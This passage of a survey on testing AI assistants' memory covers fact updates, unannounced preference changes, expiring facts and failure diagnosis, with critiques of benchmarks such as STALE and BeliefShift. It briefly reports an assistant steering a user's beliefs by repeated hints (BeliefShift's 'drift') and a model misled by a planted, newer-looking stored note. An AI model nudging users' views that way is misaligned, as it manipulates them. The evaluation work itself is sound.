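| MemGPT | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.940 | 0.600 |
| SCM | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.650 |

In the observation setting, plain retrieval fell from 0.92 on single facts to 0.45 on updates, about what a model would score if it received both the old and new statements and picked one at random. Both statements concern the forum's length, so both match the question. A list ranked by similarity doesn't necessarily show which came first, whereas a full history keeps the messages in order.

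However, the order may not have helped much. The observation scores for updates are all multiples of 0.05, which fits a test of 20 questions, so full history's lead over retrieval is probably three answers. SCM did worst on single facts but tied for best on updates, which also suggests that the scores are very noisy. Retrieval's own drop is too large to be luck, but the coin-toss explanation is still a guess because Tan and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers gave the old value.

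Yadav measured the underlying problem more directly. An embedding model gave contradictory statements an average similarity of 0.812 to the original, and restatements of the same fact 0.800. Contradictions can score this high because they may change only one detail, such as "port 8000" to "port 8080", while rewording a sentence changes more of it. The test used only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, so it is safest to treat the two averages as equal. Even then, a system can't tell from similarity alone whether a message repeats a fact or replaces it.

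Yadav's own system, MemStrata, therefore splits a statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata closes the old record. It stores when each fact began and ended and which fact replaced it. In the Delhi example, "user, lives in, Delhi" ends when "user, lives in, Mumbai" begins, and later searches return only Mumbai.

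In June 2026, Yadav tested whether corrected facts replace old ones, using four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as renamed functions, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the reader. The reader answered 95–100% of questions correctly with MemStrata, against 20–43% with plain retrieval. When it wasn't allowed to decline to answer, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time with plain retrieval and at most 3% of the time with MemStrata.

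The statements came from templates in which only one value changed, so they were ideal for MemStrata's rule. Yadav also removed every sign of age from the text, including labels such as "deprecated", which had raised plain retrieval's scores by up to 14 points in an earlier version. This is good practice when testing whether a system tracks time, but plain retrieval had none of the dates that any real chat log has, so its scores don't show how well it could do in an assistant. MemStrata also keeps outdated facts so that it can answer questions about the past, but Yadav didn't test it on such questions.

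### The LongMemEval judging rule

LongMemEval's updates are more realistic. Wu and colleagues had a language model draft about 1,000 questions of each type, then filtered and rewrote them by hand, keeping roughly 5%. Of the final 500 questions, 78 are about facts that change between sessions. People also edited about 70% of the sessions in which simulated users mention these facts in passing.

GPT-4o judges the answers, with separate instructions for updates. It should accept an answer that includes old information "as long as the updated answer is the required answer". This is reasonable, since an assistant shouldn't lose a mark for mentioning that the user used to live in Delhi. But the rule can treat very different answers alike. These are invented replies to "Where do I live?":

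| Answer | Does it identify the current home? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Mumbai." | Yes | Correct |
| "Mumbai. You moved there from Delhi." | Yes | Correct |
| "You've mentioned living in Delhi and Mumbai." | No | Possibly correct |
| "Delhi." | No | Wrong |
| "You haven't told me." | No | Wrong |

The third answer contains the updated value, so a lenient judge could accept it even though the assistant has left the user to choose. The last two answers get the same mark, although in one the assistant has kept an old fact and in the other it has lost both. Wu and colleagues checked 60 of the judge's verdicts on update questions, and human experts agreed with all of them. This agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rule well, but it doesn't show that the rule measures updating.

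A correct answer can also come from an incomplete search. Wu and colleagues found that for around 10% of correct answers, the search had missed some of the evidence. Most of these were answers to update questions for which the search had found the new value but not the old one, so the model reading the results never had to choose between them.

*MoM* partly addresses this with a separate stale rate. A judge extracts the old and new values from the evidence, and an incorrect answer counts as stale if it matches the old value. This distinguishes an outdated answer, such as "Delhi", from a failure to recall, such as "You haven't told me", but it can't catch an answer that gives both cities and passes as correct. To catch that, a tester has to look at the memory supplied to the reader. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) points out that this memory can contain the current value, an old value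 and another person's value at once, and that the accuracy of the final answers may not reveal this.

### Update scores in late 2026

The best models now correctly answer most of LongMemEval's questions about updated facts if they can read the right sessions. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) gave three OpenAI models only the sessions containing the evidence, about two per question. In a second condition, the model read one session at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone.

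| Model | With the evidence sessions | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| gpt-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| gpt-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

All 78 update cases are included, and guessing would score very low. Patel also tested models on invented histories with explicit updates, and the strongest scored 100% when they could read the full history. The correction about the Policing Forum is just as explicit, so in a short conversation it would probably be too easy for those models.

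Patel concludes that keeping memory current as facts change is a distinct problem that better models don't solve, but his examples suggest ordinary forgetting. When asked where Rachel had moved, gpt-5.4 answered from its notes that it had no information about her. Notes of 300 characters hold only a few sentences, and Patel didn't test whether facts that never changed survived in them any better.

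A longer history made the notes much less useful. On 25 of the questions, gpt-4.1-mini's score fell from 68% with two sessions to 28% with 48 sessions. The score was still 28% when the notes were allowed to be 24 times as long. The sample is too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from longer notes, since the 95% interval for that score runs from 14% to 48%.

Dutta and colleagues tested with full-length histories in October 2026, again on all 78 cases, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. Their system, MINDSET, got 54 right (69.2%). Plain retrieval got 50 (64.1%), and two other memory systems, LightMem and Nemori, got 47 each (60.3%). MemoryBank got 25 (32.1%).

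MINDSET keeps every original message and groups related ones into records. When a message arrives, it can add support to an existing record, supersede it, split off a second record for a different setting, or start an unrelated one. It does this without a language model. To decide whether something has changed over time, it calculates

T = p × min(1, 0.35c + 0.20l + 0.40z + 0.25r)

- *p* measures how much the new value conflicts with the old one, from 0 to 1.
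- *c* measures how well the contexts match, and is 0.5 if there is nothing to compare.
- *l* is 1 if the new message is at least as recent as the evidence for the old value.
- *z* is 1 if the message contains a word that signals change.
- *r* is 0 if no stored exception gives the new value, 0.5 if one does, and 1 if two or more do.

"Delhi" and "Mumbai" share no words, so *p* is 1. If the software recognises "moved" as a signal and *c* is 0.5, "I've moved to Mumbai" gives T = 0.175 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.775, which favours superseding Delhi over splitting the record. "I live in Mumbai" gives only 0.375, and MINDSET files it as an exception under a separate rule for messages that strongly conflict with a record, contain no signal of change and are the first to give the new value. Delhi therefore remains the current home until the user mentions Mumbai again, although the search can still show the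 exception to the reader.

The conflict check also leaves out preferences, because people can like many things at once, so MINDSET can't supersede a stated preference the way it supersedes an address. If a user writes "I've gone off salted caramel", *p* is 0, which is below the minimum of 0.35 for superseding a record.

MINDSET's lead of four questions over plain retrieval is too small to show that it is better. The 95% intervals are 58–78% for MINDSET and 53–74% for retrieval. MINDSET also uses a second model to reorder its search results, and Dutta and colleagues didn't test the update cases with its rules for replacing old facts switched off, so the lead could come entirely from better search.

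Dutta and colleagues' "Long Context" baseline scored 23.1%, but it was given only the last 20,000 bytes of the conversation, or around 5,000 of its 115,000 tokens. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well models do when they read a full history.

*From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CogMem system, using Qwen2.5-14B, scored 73.1% on updates. CogMem stores opinions as claims with a source and marks them as current, superseded or conflicting. Without claim records, it scored 56.7%. No whole number of correct answers out of 78 gives 56.7%, so the two runs may have used different question sets.

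Companies advertise much higher scores, usually for the whole benchmark. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, report 95.6% for their company's product, which means 22 wrong answers out of 500. They don't give a separate score for update questions, which could be anywhere from 72%, if all 22 mistakes were on those questions, to 100%, if none were. Patel quotes OpenAI's figure of 75.1% for ChatGPT on updating out-of-date context, up from 9.4% in 2024. He also notes that, according to Google's documentation, Gemini's profile of a user can take days to update, so a tester who asks too soon may mistake a delay for a failure.

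None of these scores measures whether unrelated facts remained intact. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT by hand in August 2024, it usually saved a fact straight away but often altered it later while compressing its memories.

*DyadMem* comes closer by scoring changes to the memory itself. It gave each of 20 models the correct existing memories and the correct new ones, and the model had to choose what to delete and what to add. It scored deletions with F1, which penalises both wrong deletions and missed ones. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, scored 41.0 out of 100, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored 30.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.3. These low scores could mean that models keep too much, delete too much or both. The score also leaves out sessions in which nothing should change, where any deletion would be a mistake.

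### Other people, plans and requests to forget

Some messages resemble updates but shouldn't replace the stored fact. These examples all start with a user who has said "I live in Delhi":

| Next message | Where do I live? | What else to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "My brother thinks I live in Mumbai." | Delhi | Where does my brother think I live? |
| "I might move to Mumbai next year." | Delhi | Am I thinking of moving? |
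| "Please forget where I live." | The assistant should no longer know | What is my job? |

The system has to remember who said what when it stores statements by or about other people. Liao and colleagues tested this with 150 invented pairs of a fact and an opinion, such as "Jon was fired" and "Gina thinks Jon being fired was a mistake". When asked for the fact, ordinary retrieval picked the opinion in 64 cases. CogMem, which leaves out opinions unless asked for one, did so in nine. It also never merges claims from different speakers, so another person's belief can't overwrite the user's statement.

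An assistant that keeps track of who said what must still decide whom to believe. If the user says the Policing Forum lasts four days but its organiser emails to say it lasts one, the assistant should probably trust the organiser. The tester needs to decide in advance which source to trust for each fact, or the answer key will be arbitrary.

A tentative statement needs at least two versions of the test, one in which the user later confirms the move and another in which they decide to stay in Delhi. An assistant that ignores every mention of Mumbai would pass the second version but fail the first. MINDSET's rule about isolated conflicts helps prevent early updates, and MINDSET also keeps plans out of the conflict check. But if it mistakes "I might move" for a statement about where the user lives, it could treat the word "move" as a signal of change, which would make an early update more likely.

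Asking an assistant to forget a fact is different from telling it that the fact is no longer true. If a user leaves a climbing club, the assistant should stop treating them as a member but may still remember that they belonged. If they ask it to forget the club, it shouldn't bring up the membership at all. *DyadMem* doesn't test this difference because it deletes a fact that has ended, without adding a replacement, and its questions rely only on memories that are still valid.

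Designs that preserve history make forgetting harder. MemStrata keeps facts that no longer hold, and MINDSET keeps the original messages, so marking Delhi as superseded would leave it in the store. A tester should search the stored records as well as ask the assistant, because a model may not mention a fact it can still retrieve. *Engram Injection* (2026), a study of memories stored inside a model's own parameters, divides facts into those to forget and those to keep, then checks whether deletion changes the memories that should remain. The same check would work for the user in Delhi. After a request to forget the address, the assistant should be unable to retrieve it but still able to recall the user's job.

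## Testing for changes the user does not announce

A user praises carbonara, fondue, duck confit, croissants and cheesecake in five conversations over a year, and an assistant reasonably infers that they love rich food. Then they write, "My doctor has put me on a low-fat diet for my gallstones, so can you help me move Friday's lunch meeting?" The user doesn't mention their earlier remarks, as they would in a stated correction, but fondue is now a bad suggestion if they later ask what to cook at the weekend.

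### What the user likes, chooses and should hear

It would be a mistake to record that the user no longer likes rich food. They may love fondue as much as ever and miss it badly. The diet changes what they choose to eat, and therefore what the assistant should suggest. Other remarks would have different effects:

| Later remark | Do they like rich food? | Do they choose it now? | What to suggest for dinner |
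|---|---|---|---|
| "My doctor has put me on a low-fat diet." | Probably | Probably not | A low-fat dish |
| "I find creamy sauces sickly these days." | Less than before | Less often | Something lighter |
| "I had a salad for lunch yesterday." | Yes | Probably | A rich dish is still fine |
| "My father's doctor wants him to eat less fat." | Yes | Probably | A rich dish, unless the father is coming |
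| "The doctor says I can eat normally again." | Probably | Perhaps | A rich dish, or a question first |

An assistant that dropped the preference whenever anyone mentioned health would pass the first row and fail the fourth. The last row is a problem for systems that overwrite old preferences, because they cannot restore the earlier one when the diet ends.

*PairPref* (2026) describes a test of the last column. It pairs the same preference and request with two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The model picks from four replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated request. For the dieter, "I know you love fondue, but grilled fish would suit your diet" and plain "grilled fish" both avoid the fat, and the test records which one the model picks.

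*PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when storing preferences. If a user likes coffee and then says they are trying to cut caffeine, the system keeps the preference but marks it as challenged. If the user has switched to tea, the newer record supersedes the old one.

### STALE

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call the dieter's kind of message an implicit conflict. A later message makes an earlier belief about the user wrong, but no message says so. Their benchmark, published in May, has 400 scenarios divided equally between two types:

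- In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. A user who cycles to work later says they broke a leg playing basketball.

The medical diet is a propagated conflict, because a change in health affects what the user eats.

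Language models wrote the scenarios from a list of 104 everyday attributes. GPT-5.2, which wrote the later message in each pair, also checked the pairs and rejected any whose conflict was too obvious. Chao and colleagues describe the scenarios as expert-validated, meaning that at least one member of the research team reviewed each one. The two messages are in separate sessions of a 50-session history of about 150,000 tokens. The researchers removed any filler that might hint at the change.

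Each scenario has three questions, or probes, for a total of 1,200. The diet versions here are invented.

| Probe | Cycling | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | Does the user still eat rich food? |
| Resisting a false premise | Since the user cycles to work, which scenic route should they try? | Since the user has fondue every Friday, which cheese should they buy? |
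| Acting on the new state | How should I get to the office tomorrow? | What should I cook on Friday? |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the written answers, and its verdicts matched human verdicts 95.8% of the time. Each cell gives the score for direct conflicts first, then the score for propagated conflicts.

| System | Noticing | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
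| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

The three memory systems at the bottom all use GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any existing model or system. CUPMem is a prototype built by Chao and colleagues. It checks each new message for old memories the message might undermine, and marks them as stale, replaced or unresolved before anyone asks a question.

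Guessing would score 50% on the first probe, which has a yes-or-no answer, but close to zero on the last two. GPT-5.4 scored 9% on propagated conflicts, far below 50%, so it wasn't guessing. It usually either treated the old belief as current or gave no usable answer.

Models that noticed a change did not always act on it. Qwen3.5-27B noticed 76% of direct conflicts but acted on only 39%. LightMem's search results included the new message in 67.8% of the cases that tested whether it would act on a change, but it still failed 78.6% of those.

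The premise scores are harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, a user with a broken leg asks for a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day. The user still owns the bike, so a helpful assistant might simply write the plan. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. According to the answer key, they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday in Arizona.

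A bigger limitation is that every STALE scenario contains a real change. An assistant that answered "that may no longer be true" to everything would score perfectly on noticing changes and probably do well on false premises. CUPMem scores high on those two probes but much lower on acting on them, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it. Without scenarios in which nothing changed, STALE can't show whether CUPMem is good at detecting changes or retires too many memories.

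Chao and colleagues also timed each question so that the new state would still apply. For example, they asked about the commute before the leg had healed.

Later scores vary a lot with the set-up. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (November 2026) reports 52.0% for its own system, StateGraph, and 51.7% for CUPMem, which originally scored 68.0%. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 88.8% on propagated conflicts with Gemini 3 Flash, but they turned the scenarios into tasks in which an agent rejoins a team after an absence. One of their simple comparison methods scored 70.3% on these tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46.0% on the original propagated questions, so the new version is probably easier.

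### Preferences that change over many sessions

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, the predecessor of PersonaMem-v2. It covers 20 invented users over up to 60 sessions, on topics from food to therapy, while events change their preferences. In one history, a user who likes pizza discovers a gluten allergy and starts looking into gluten-free options.

There are about 6,000 questions of seven types, each with four possible replies. The wrong replies are outdated or irrelevant. These are the 2025 results for 15 models with histories of up to 128,000 tokens, where guessing would score 25%:

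| Question type | What the right reply does | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a change | Recalls that an allergy led the user away from Italian food | 72% | 84% |
| Full history of a preference | Recalls that the user disliked cooking classes, then became interested | 62% | 73% |
| Shared facts | Recalls that the user made a playlist for friends | 46% | 65% |
| Latest preference | Recalls that the user now prefers Mediterranean food | 43% | 59% |
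| Recommendation | Suggests something that fits the current preference | 43% | 57% |
| New situation | Applies a liking for fixed yoga classes to meal deliveries | 36% | 54% |
| New ideas | Suggests a restaurant the user hasn't tried | 18% | 28% |

GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tied for the best overall score, 52%. As with STALE, models were better at describing a change than at using it. On average, they scored below chance when asked for new ideas, probably because something the user already knows, such as a familiar restaurant, looks like a personalised answer.

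Many of PersonaMem's changes are less hidden than STALE's. In one example, the user announces the change by saying "I prefer Mediterranean cuisine now." The same user later mentions going to an Italian restaurant yesterday. The reply marked correct expresses pleasure but mentions that the user now prefers Mediterranean food, so one dinner does not overturn the preference. STALE has no case in which a single contrary event should leave a preference unchanged.

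More recent scores come mostly from small models. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, tested nine methods in August, most with Qwen2.5-7B. Their own system scored 73.5% on histories of 32,000 tokens and 62.0% on histories of 128,000. The best competitor scored 64.5% and 55.4%, Mem0 scored 48.5% and 39.7%, and a model given the full history scored 42.2% and 20.7%.

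Han and colleagues trained their system on 423 PersonaMem questions, which gives it an advantage over methods such as Mem0 that had no such training. Most of their short-history scores are consistent with a test of 166 questions. With that many questions, the 95% interval for a score of 73.5% is 66% to 80%.

### Telling a change of mind from drift

Opinions raise a further problem because the assistant may have helped change them. Suppose a user who thinks butter is harmless reads a new study and changes their mind. Another user reads nothing, but their assistant keeps hinting that butter is bad until they agree. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) calls the first case revision and the second drift. It also uses "drift" for a different failure, in which the assistant increasingly echoes the user.

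Their benchmark, from March, has 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. After each session, annotators rated the user's views on several scales from −1 to +1. Some sessions introduce new evidence. Others introduce none but are written to test whether the model nudges the user. The model predicts the ratings, and three of the four measures depend on its predictions:

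- Revision accuracy measures how closely the model follows a change after new evidence. Predicting no change scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1.
- Drift coherence is supposed to measure whether the model's predictions stay steady when there is no new evidence, with 1 as the best score.
- Evidence sensitivity is the share of evidence sessions in which the prediction moves by more than 0.15, minus the same share for sessions without evidence.

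The fourth, contradiction resolution, is a human rating of whether the model acknowledges and reconciles conflicting statements. These are the results for three 2024 models that could also search earlier sessions:

| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift coherence | Contradiction resolution | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | +0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | +0.63 |
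| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.58 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off, in which those that follow real changes well also drift. But the published formula for drift coherence doesn't support this. It is

1 − average cosine similarity between the predicted change and the user's true change

Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the user's true view doesn't change, the formula gives 1 however much the model's prediction changes. Random changes in the prediction would also score about 1. If the view changes slightly, a model that follows it correctly scores lower. GPT-4o's score of 0.61 could therefore mean that it followed small changes well. The two scores in the trade-off would then measure the same ability, with one rising and the other falling as the model improves.

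Evidence sensitivity avoids this fault, but none of the prediction scores can show that a model changed anyone's mind, because the models only read finished transcripts. To measure influence, a tester could have the same simulated users talk to either the assistant or a neutral one and compare their views afterwards.

Evidence is also a poor test of whether a change of taste is real, because a user can stop liking creamy sauces without evidence to justify it.

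### Facts that expire

Some facts stop being true without anything replacing them. If a user starts a low-fat diet in January to prepare for an operation in March, a system that updates a fact only when it receives a new value may still recommend steamed fish in August. But the assistant has no record of what the user eats by then, so the best reply might be to ask whether the user is still on the diet.

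Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tested this in November with 909 invented users, whose histories cover roughly two to four years. They divided the facts into five classes:

| Class | Share of facts | How long a fact stays valid | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 26% | 90 days to 10 years | A profession |
| Routine | 42% | 2 to 21 days, but it keeps recurring | A repeated habit |
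| Contested | 20% | Until the user revises it | A current project |
| Transient | 7% | 1 to 10 days | Today's lunch |
| One-shot | 4% | 15 to 90 days | A single mention with a medium lifespan |

The right answer is a fact's value until the fact expires, and "Unknown" after that. A system that always answered "Unknown" would get every expired fact right and every valid one wrong. One method designed to retain everything scored 82% on valid facts and 0% on expired ones.

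An assistant can't set a fact's expiry date from its type alone. A diet before an operation lasts weeks, while a gluten-free diet for coeliac disease lasts for life. In the invented histories, the content of a fact explained at most 36% of the variation in how stable it was (an R² of 0.36), and the rest depended on the user. But Gemini 3.7 Flash generated those histories, so the figure isn't an estimate for real people.

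A retrieval system with a 122-billion-parameter model managing its memory averaged 53% across the five classes when it had to infer which facts were still valid, and 82% when it was given their true lifespans. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's own system, which stores facts in the parameters of a much smaller model, averaged 56%.

Inferred preferences can fade too. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes changes in interests extracted from a million records of real user activity. In 13% of cases an old interest faded, and in 8% a new one emerged. Sudden bursts were the hardest to classify, since they could be the start of a lasting interest or a temporary one, such as a week spent planning a cruise. When the models failed, they often brought back one of these temporary interests after it had expired.

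### How much evidence should overturn an inference

Suppose 5% of people who love rich food lose the taste for it within a year, and an assistant is certain that a user loved it a year ago. The probability that the user still does is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. This is true whether the assistant inferred the taste from five remarks or fifty, because old remarks can't rule out a change since then.

Now the user mentions having a salad. Say that someone who still loves rich food would mention one with probability 0.2, and someone who has gone off it would do so with probability 0.6. Each independent mention divides the odds by three:

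19 → 6.3 → 2.1 → 0.7

The third salad makes a change of taste more likely than not. If 30% of people lost the taste within a year, the odds against a change would start at 2.3 to 1, and a single salad would be enough. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how long such preferences usually last.

A user who probably loves rich food, at odds of 19 to 1, might mention being on a medical diet. If people who love rich food and people who don't are equally likely to need the diet, the remark doesn't change those odds. But it might lower the probability that the user chooses a rich dinner from 0.9 to 0.1.

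The best suggestion also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If offering fondue to someone still on the diet is ten times as bad as offering fish to someone who has finished it, the assistant should offer fish whenever the probability that the diet continues is above 1/11, or about 9%. Asking the user whether the diet has ended may be better than either suggestion.

Choi and colleagues use a simpler rule that counts evidence. If *S* retrieved records support a preference and *C* contradict it, its validity is

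(S + α) / (S + C + 2α)

where α is a constant that moderates the score when there are few records. With α = 1, five supporting dishes and one contradicting remark give 6/8, or 0.75. With fifty dishes, the same remark leaves validity at 0.96. The rule treats a doctor's instruction and a salad as equal, and it makes an old preference harder to dislodge the more often the user has mentioned it.

Giving validity half the weight in the ranking, rather than none, raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on PersonaMem from 42.6% to 46.4% on long histories but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.5% on short ones.

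Clinging to an old preference and chasing a single remark are opposite errors, and reducing one can increase the other. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* reports them separately:

| Version of StateGraph | Retired a valid memory | Kept an invalid memory |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Without cautious revision | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| Without following a change's consequences | 7.0% | 58.0% |
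| Language model decides alone | 29.0% | 42.0% |

Removing the cautious step caught slightly more invalid memories but wrongly retired almost five times as many valid ones.

An assistant can't reliably handle unannounced changes by trusting the newest remark. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models a calendar entry with the correct meeting room and a stored note with an old one. The 8-billion-parameter model always ignored the note in its plain form. When the researchers made the note look newer and more plausible, the model chose the old room every time, compared with a third of the time expected from guessing among the three options.

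An overall score can hide which error a system makes. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ sharply in how readily they update. Some tests also reward only one tendency. In the preference test that *TEPA* (2026) describes, newer feedback always determines the right answer, so an assistant that updates its view of the user's preferences after every remark would do well.

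A tester could measure both errors with the dieter example. One version of the history would add salads one at a time until the assistant stops suggesting fondue, and another would add only the doctor's instruction. A good assistant should keep suggesting fondue after one or two salads, stop as soon as the doctor's instruction appears, and still know in both versions that the user has loved fondue.

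## Finding out which step failed

A user has praised five sweet and salty dishes, such as salted maple ice cream and pecan praline. Months later they ask which ice cream to order, and the assistant recommends lemon. Several faults could produce this recommendation, and each needs a different repair. The assistant may never have saved the remarks, or it may have saved them only as "enjoys snacks". The search may have returned other memories instead. Or the model may have received all five remarks but failed to identify what the dishes had in common.

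### Five checks

A tester can tell the causes apart by looking at the stored memories and then repeating the request with more and more help:

1. Look in the memory store for the five dishes, or for a conclusion drawn from them.
2. Give the model the right stored records by hand, in place of whatever the search returned, and repeat the request.
3. Put the original messages right next to the request and leave out the rest of the history.
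4. Keep those messages there, but ask for the preference outright: "Which flavours do I like?"
5. Tell the model that the user likes sweet and salty food, and ask again which ice cream to order.

The table shows what different results would mean if the assistant got the request wrong in normal use.

| 1. In the store | 2. Request with stored records | 3. Request with original messages | 4. Direct question | 5. Request with preference stated | What failed |
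|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five dishes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Search |
| Nothing about food | Can't be run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Saving |
| "Enjoys snacks" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Summarising |
| All five dishes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Inferring the taste |
| All five dishes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Inferring the taste without a prompt |
| All five dishes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Applying the taste |

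The last row may also mean that the task is bad, since someone who has just eaten a salty meal might well want lemon.

A model can pass a check by luck. If every question has four options, a model that guesses each time will pass at least one of checks 2 to 5 about 68% of the time, so a tester needs many questions or several runs of each. An assistant with no memory might also recommend salted caramel because it is popular. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The same model answers every question with and without the retrieved memories, and a judge records whether the memories improved the answer, made it worse or made no difference.

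With enough questions, the checks can measure how much each step lowers the score. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes three runs: normal use, a perfect search of whatever the assistant stored, and the correct evidence supplied directly. If the scores are 50%, 70% and 90%, subtraction attributes 20 points of the loss to search, 20 to writing to memory, and the last 10 to the model's use of the evidence.

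*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports a similar breakdown of errors for two kinds of memory. Plain retrieval fell 45 points short of a perfect score on average, and supplying the right stored passages recovered 36 of those points. Notes written by a model fell roughly 60 points short, but supplying the right notes recovered only about 4. Most of that loss came from notes that lacked usable information, which a better search engine would not have fixed.

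With a closed product such as ChatGPT, a tester can't see everything in the store or choose which records reach the model. The tester can still run checks 3 to 5 in a fresh chat without memory. These show whether the model could have answered from the right messages, but they can't distinguish a failure to save from a failure to search.

### Details that disappear in storage

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, May 2026) automated much of this procedure. GPT-5-mini reads the stored memories, the retrieved ones and the correct answer, then looks for the earliest fault. It checks whether the store contains any trace of the information, whether the important detail survived, whether the search found it, and whether the model being tested used it.

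Records often lose detail. Garg and colleagues give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts". The shorter record is true but leaves out the severity. An assistant that has it would correctly answer whether the user has an allergy, but may still give bad advice about a biscuit that "may contain traces of nuts".

In one test case, a character called Thorne starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system stored that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes, but it didn't store the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at a motivation of 5, the model said "Probably not" and added that he might tinker. The correct answer is no, but the model's reply was sensible given those records.

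Abstraction can lose a stated fact in the same way. Suppose a user says that sushi is their favourite food and the system stores "likes Asian food". The assistant might still be able to recommend a restaurant from that record, but it may suggest a curry house, and it can no longer name the user's favourite food. A tester who asked only about general tastes would miss this. Compression that helps the assistant answer a reflective question can remove the detail needed for a factual one, so it is worth asking both kinds of question about the same remark.

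To find out how much damage compression does, Garg and colleagues compared four memory systems with one that stores every conversation word for word. The verbatim system can't lose a detail in storage. It did best on rules like Thorne's and worst on questions that need several separate facts, such as which hats to pack for a user who has mentioned a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat in different conversations. Its errors on those questions came from search. Which system is better therefore depends on what users ask.

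Mem0 had a different problem. It stored short statements accurately but failed to save many details from long descriptions of a person. Garg and colleagues also tried stronger models inside the memory systems, but accuracy mostly didn't improve, and sometimes it fell because the stronger models wrote longer memories.

Automated diagnosis works well when the faults are clear. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 358 of 364 memories, and the six disagreements were all between neighbouring faults, such as a failure to save and a bad summary. These two faults are hard to tell apart in one of the paper's examples. A character called Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, but the stored version is that Pixel is *often* drawn to that spot. Garg and colleagues call this a storage failure, although by their own rules a record saved without its key detail is a summary failure.

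Neither the people nor GPT-5-mini found a reasoning error in any of the 364 memories, so the comparison can't show whether the model would recognise one. This matters because Garg and colleagues conclude that reasoning errors are rare.

### Supplying the correct evidence

Some evidence never appears in the user's words. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 20 invented users who send photos and voice messages as well as text. In the explicit condition, the user states something or makes it the subject of a photo. In the implicit condition, the clue is a background detail, such as a yoga mat at the edge of several pictures or the sound of chopping and frying behind messages about other things. Each implicit preference recurs in at least three planned events, usually spread over most of a year.

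"Implicit" has a narrower meaning here than in the tests described earlier, because the user's words aren't supposed to reveal the answer at all. Most of the tested systems work only with text, so other models first described the photos and recordings in words.

The test has 2,674 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Hu and colleagues removed 525 others that two models had answered correctly in all six attempts without any history. The scores below are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged over three kinds of question: recalling a person or object, recognising a pattern, and making a recommendation.

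| What the model or person had | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 30.0% | 25.7% |
| Plain retrieval | 72.2% | 33.7% |
| Full-history baseline | 76.9% | 38.3% |
| Correct evidence supplied | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| People reading the history as text | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| *Guessing* | 25% | 25% |

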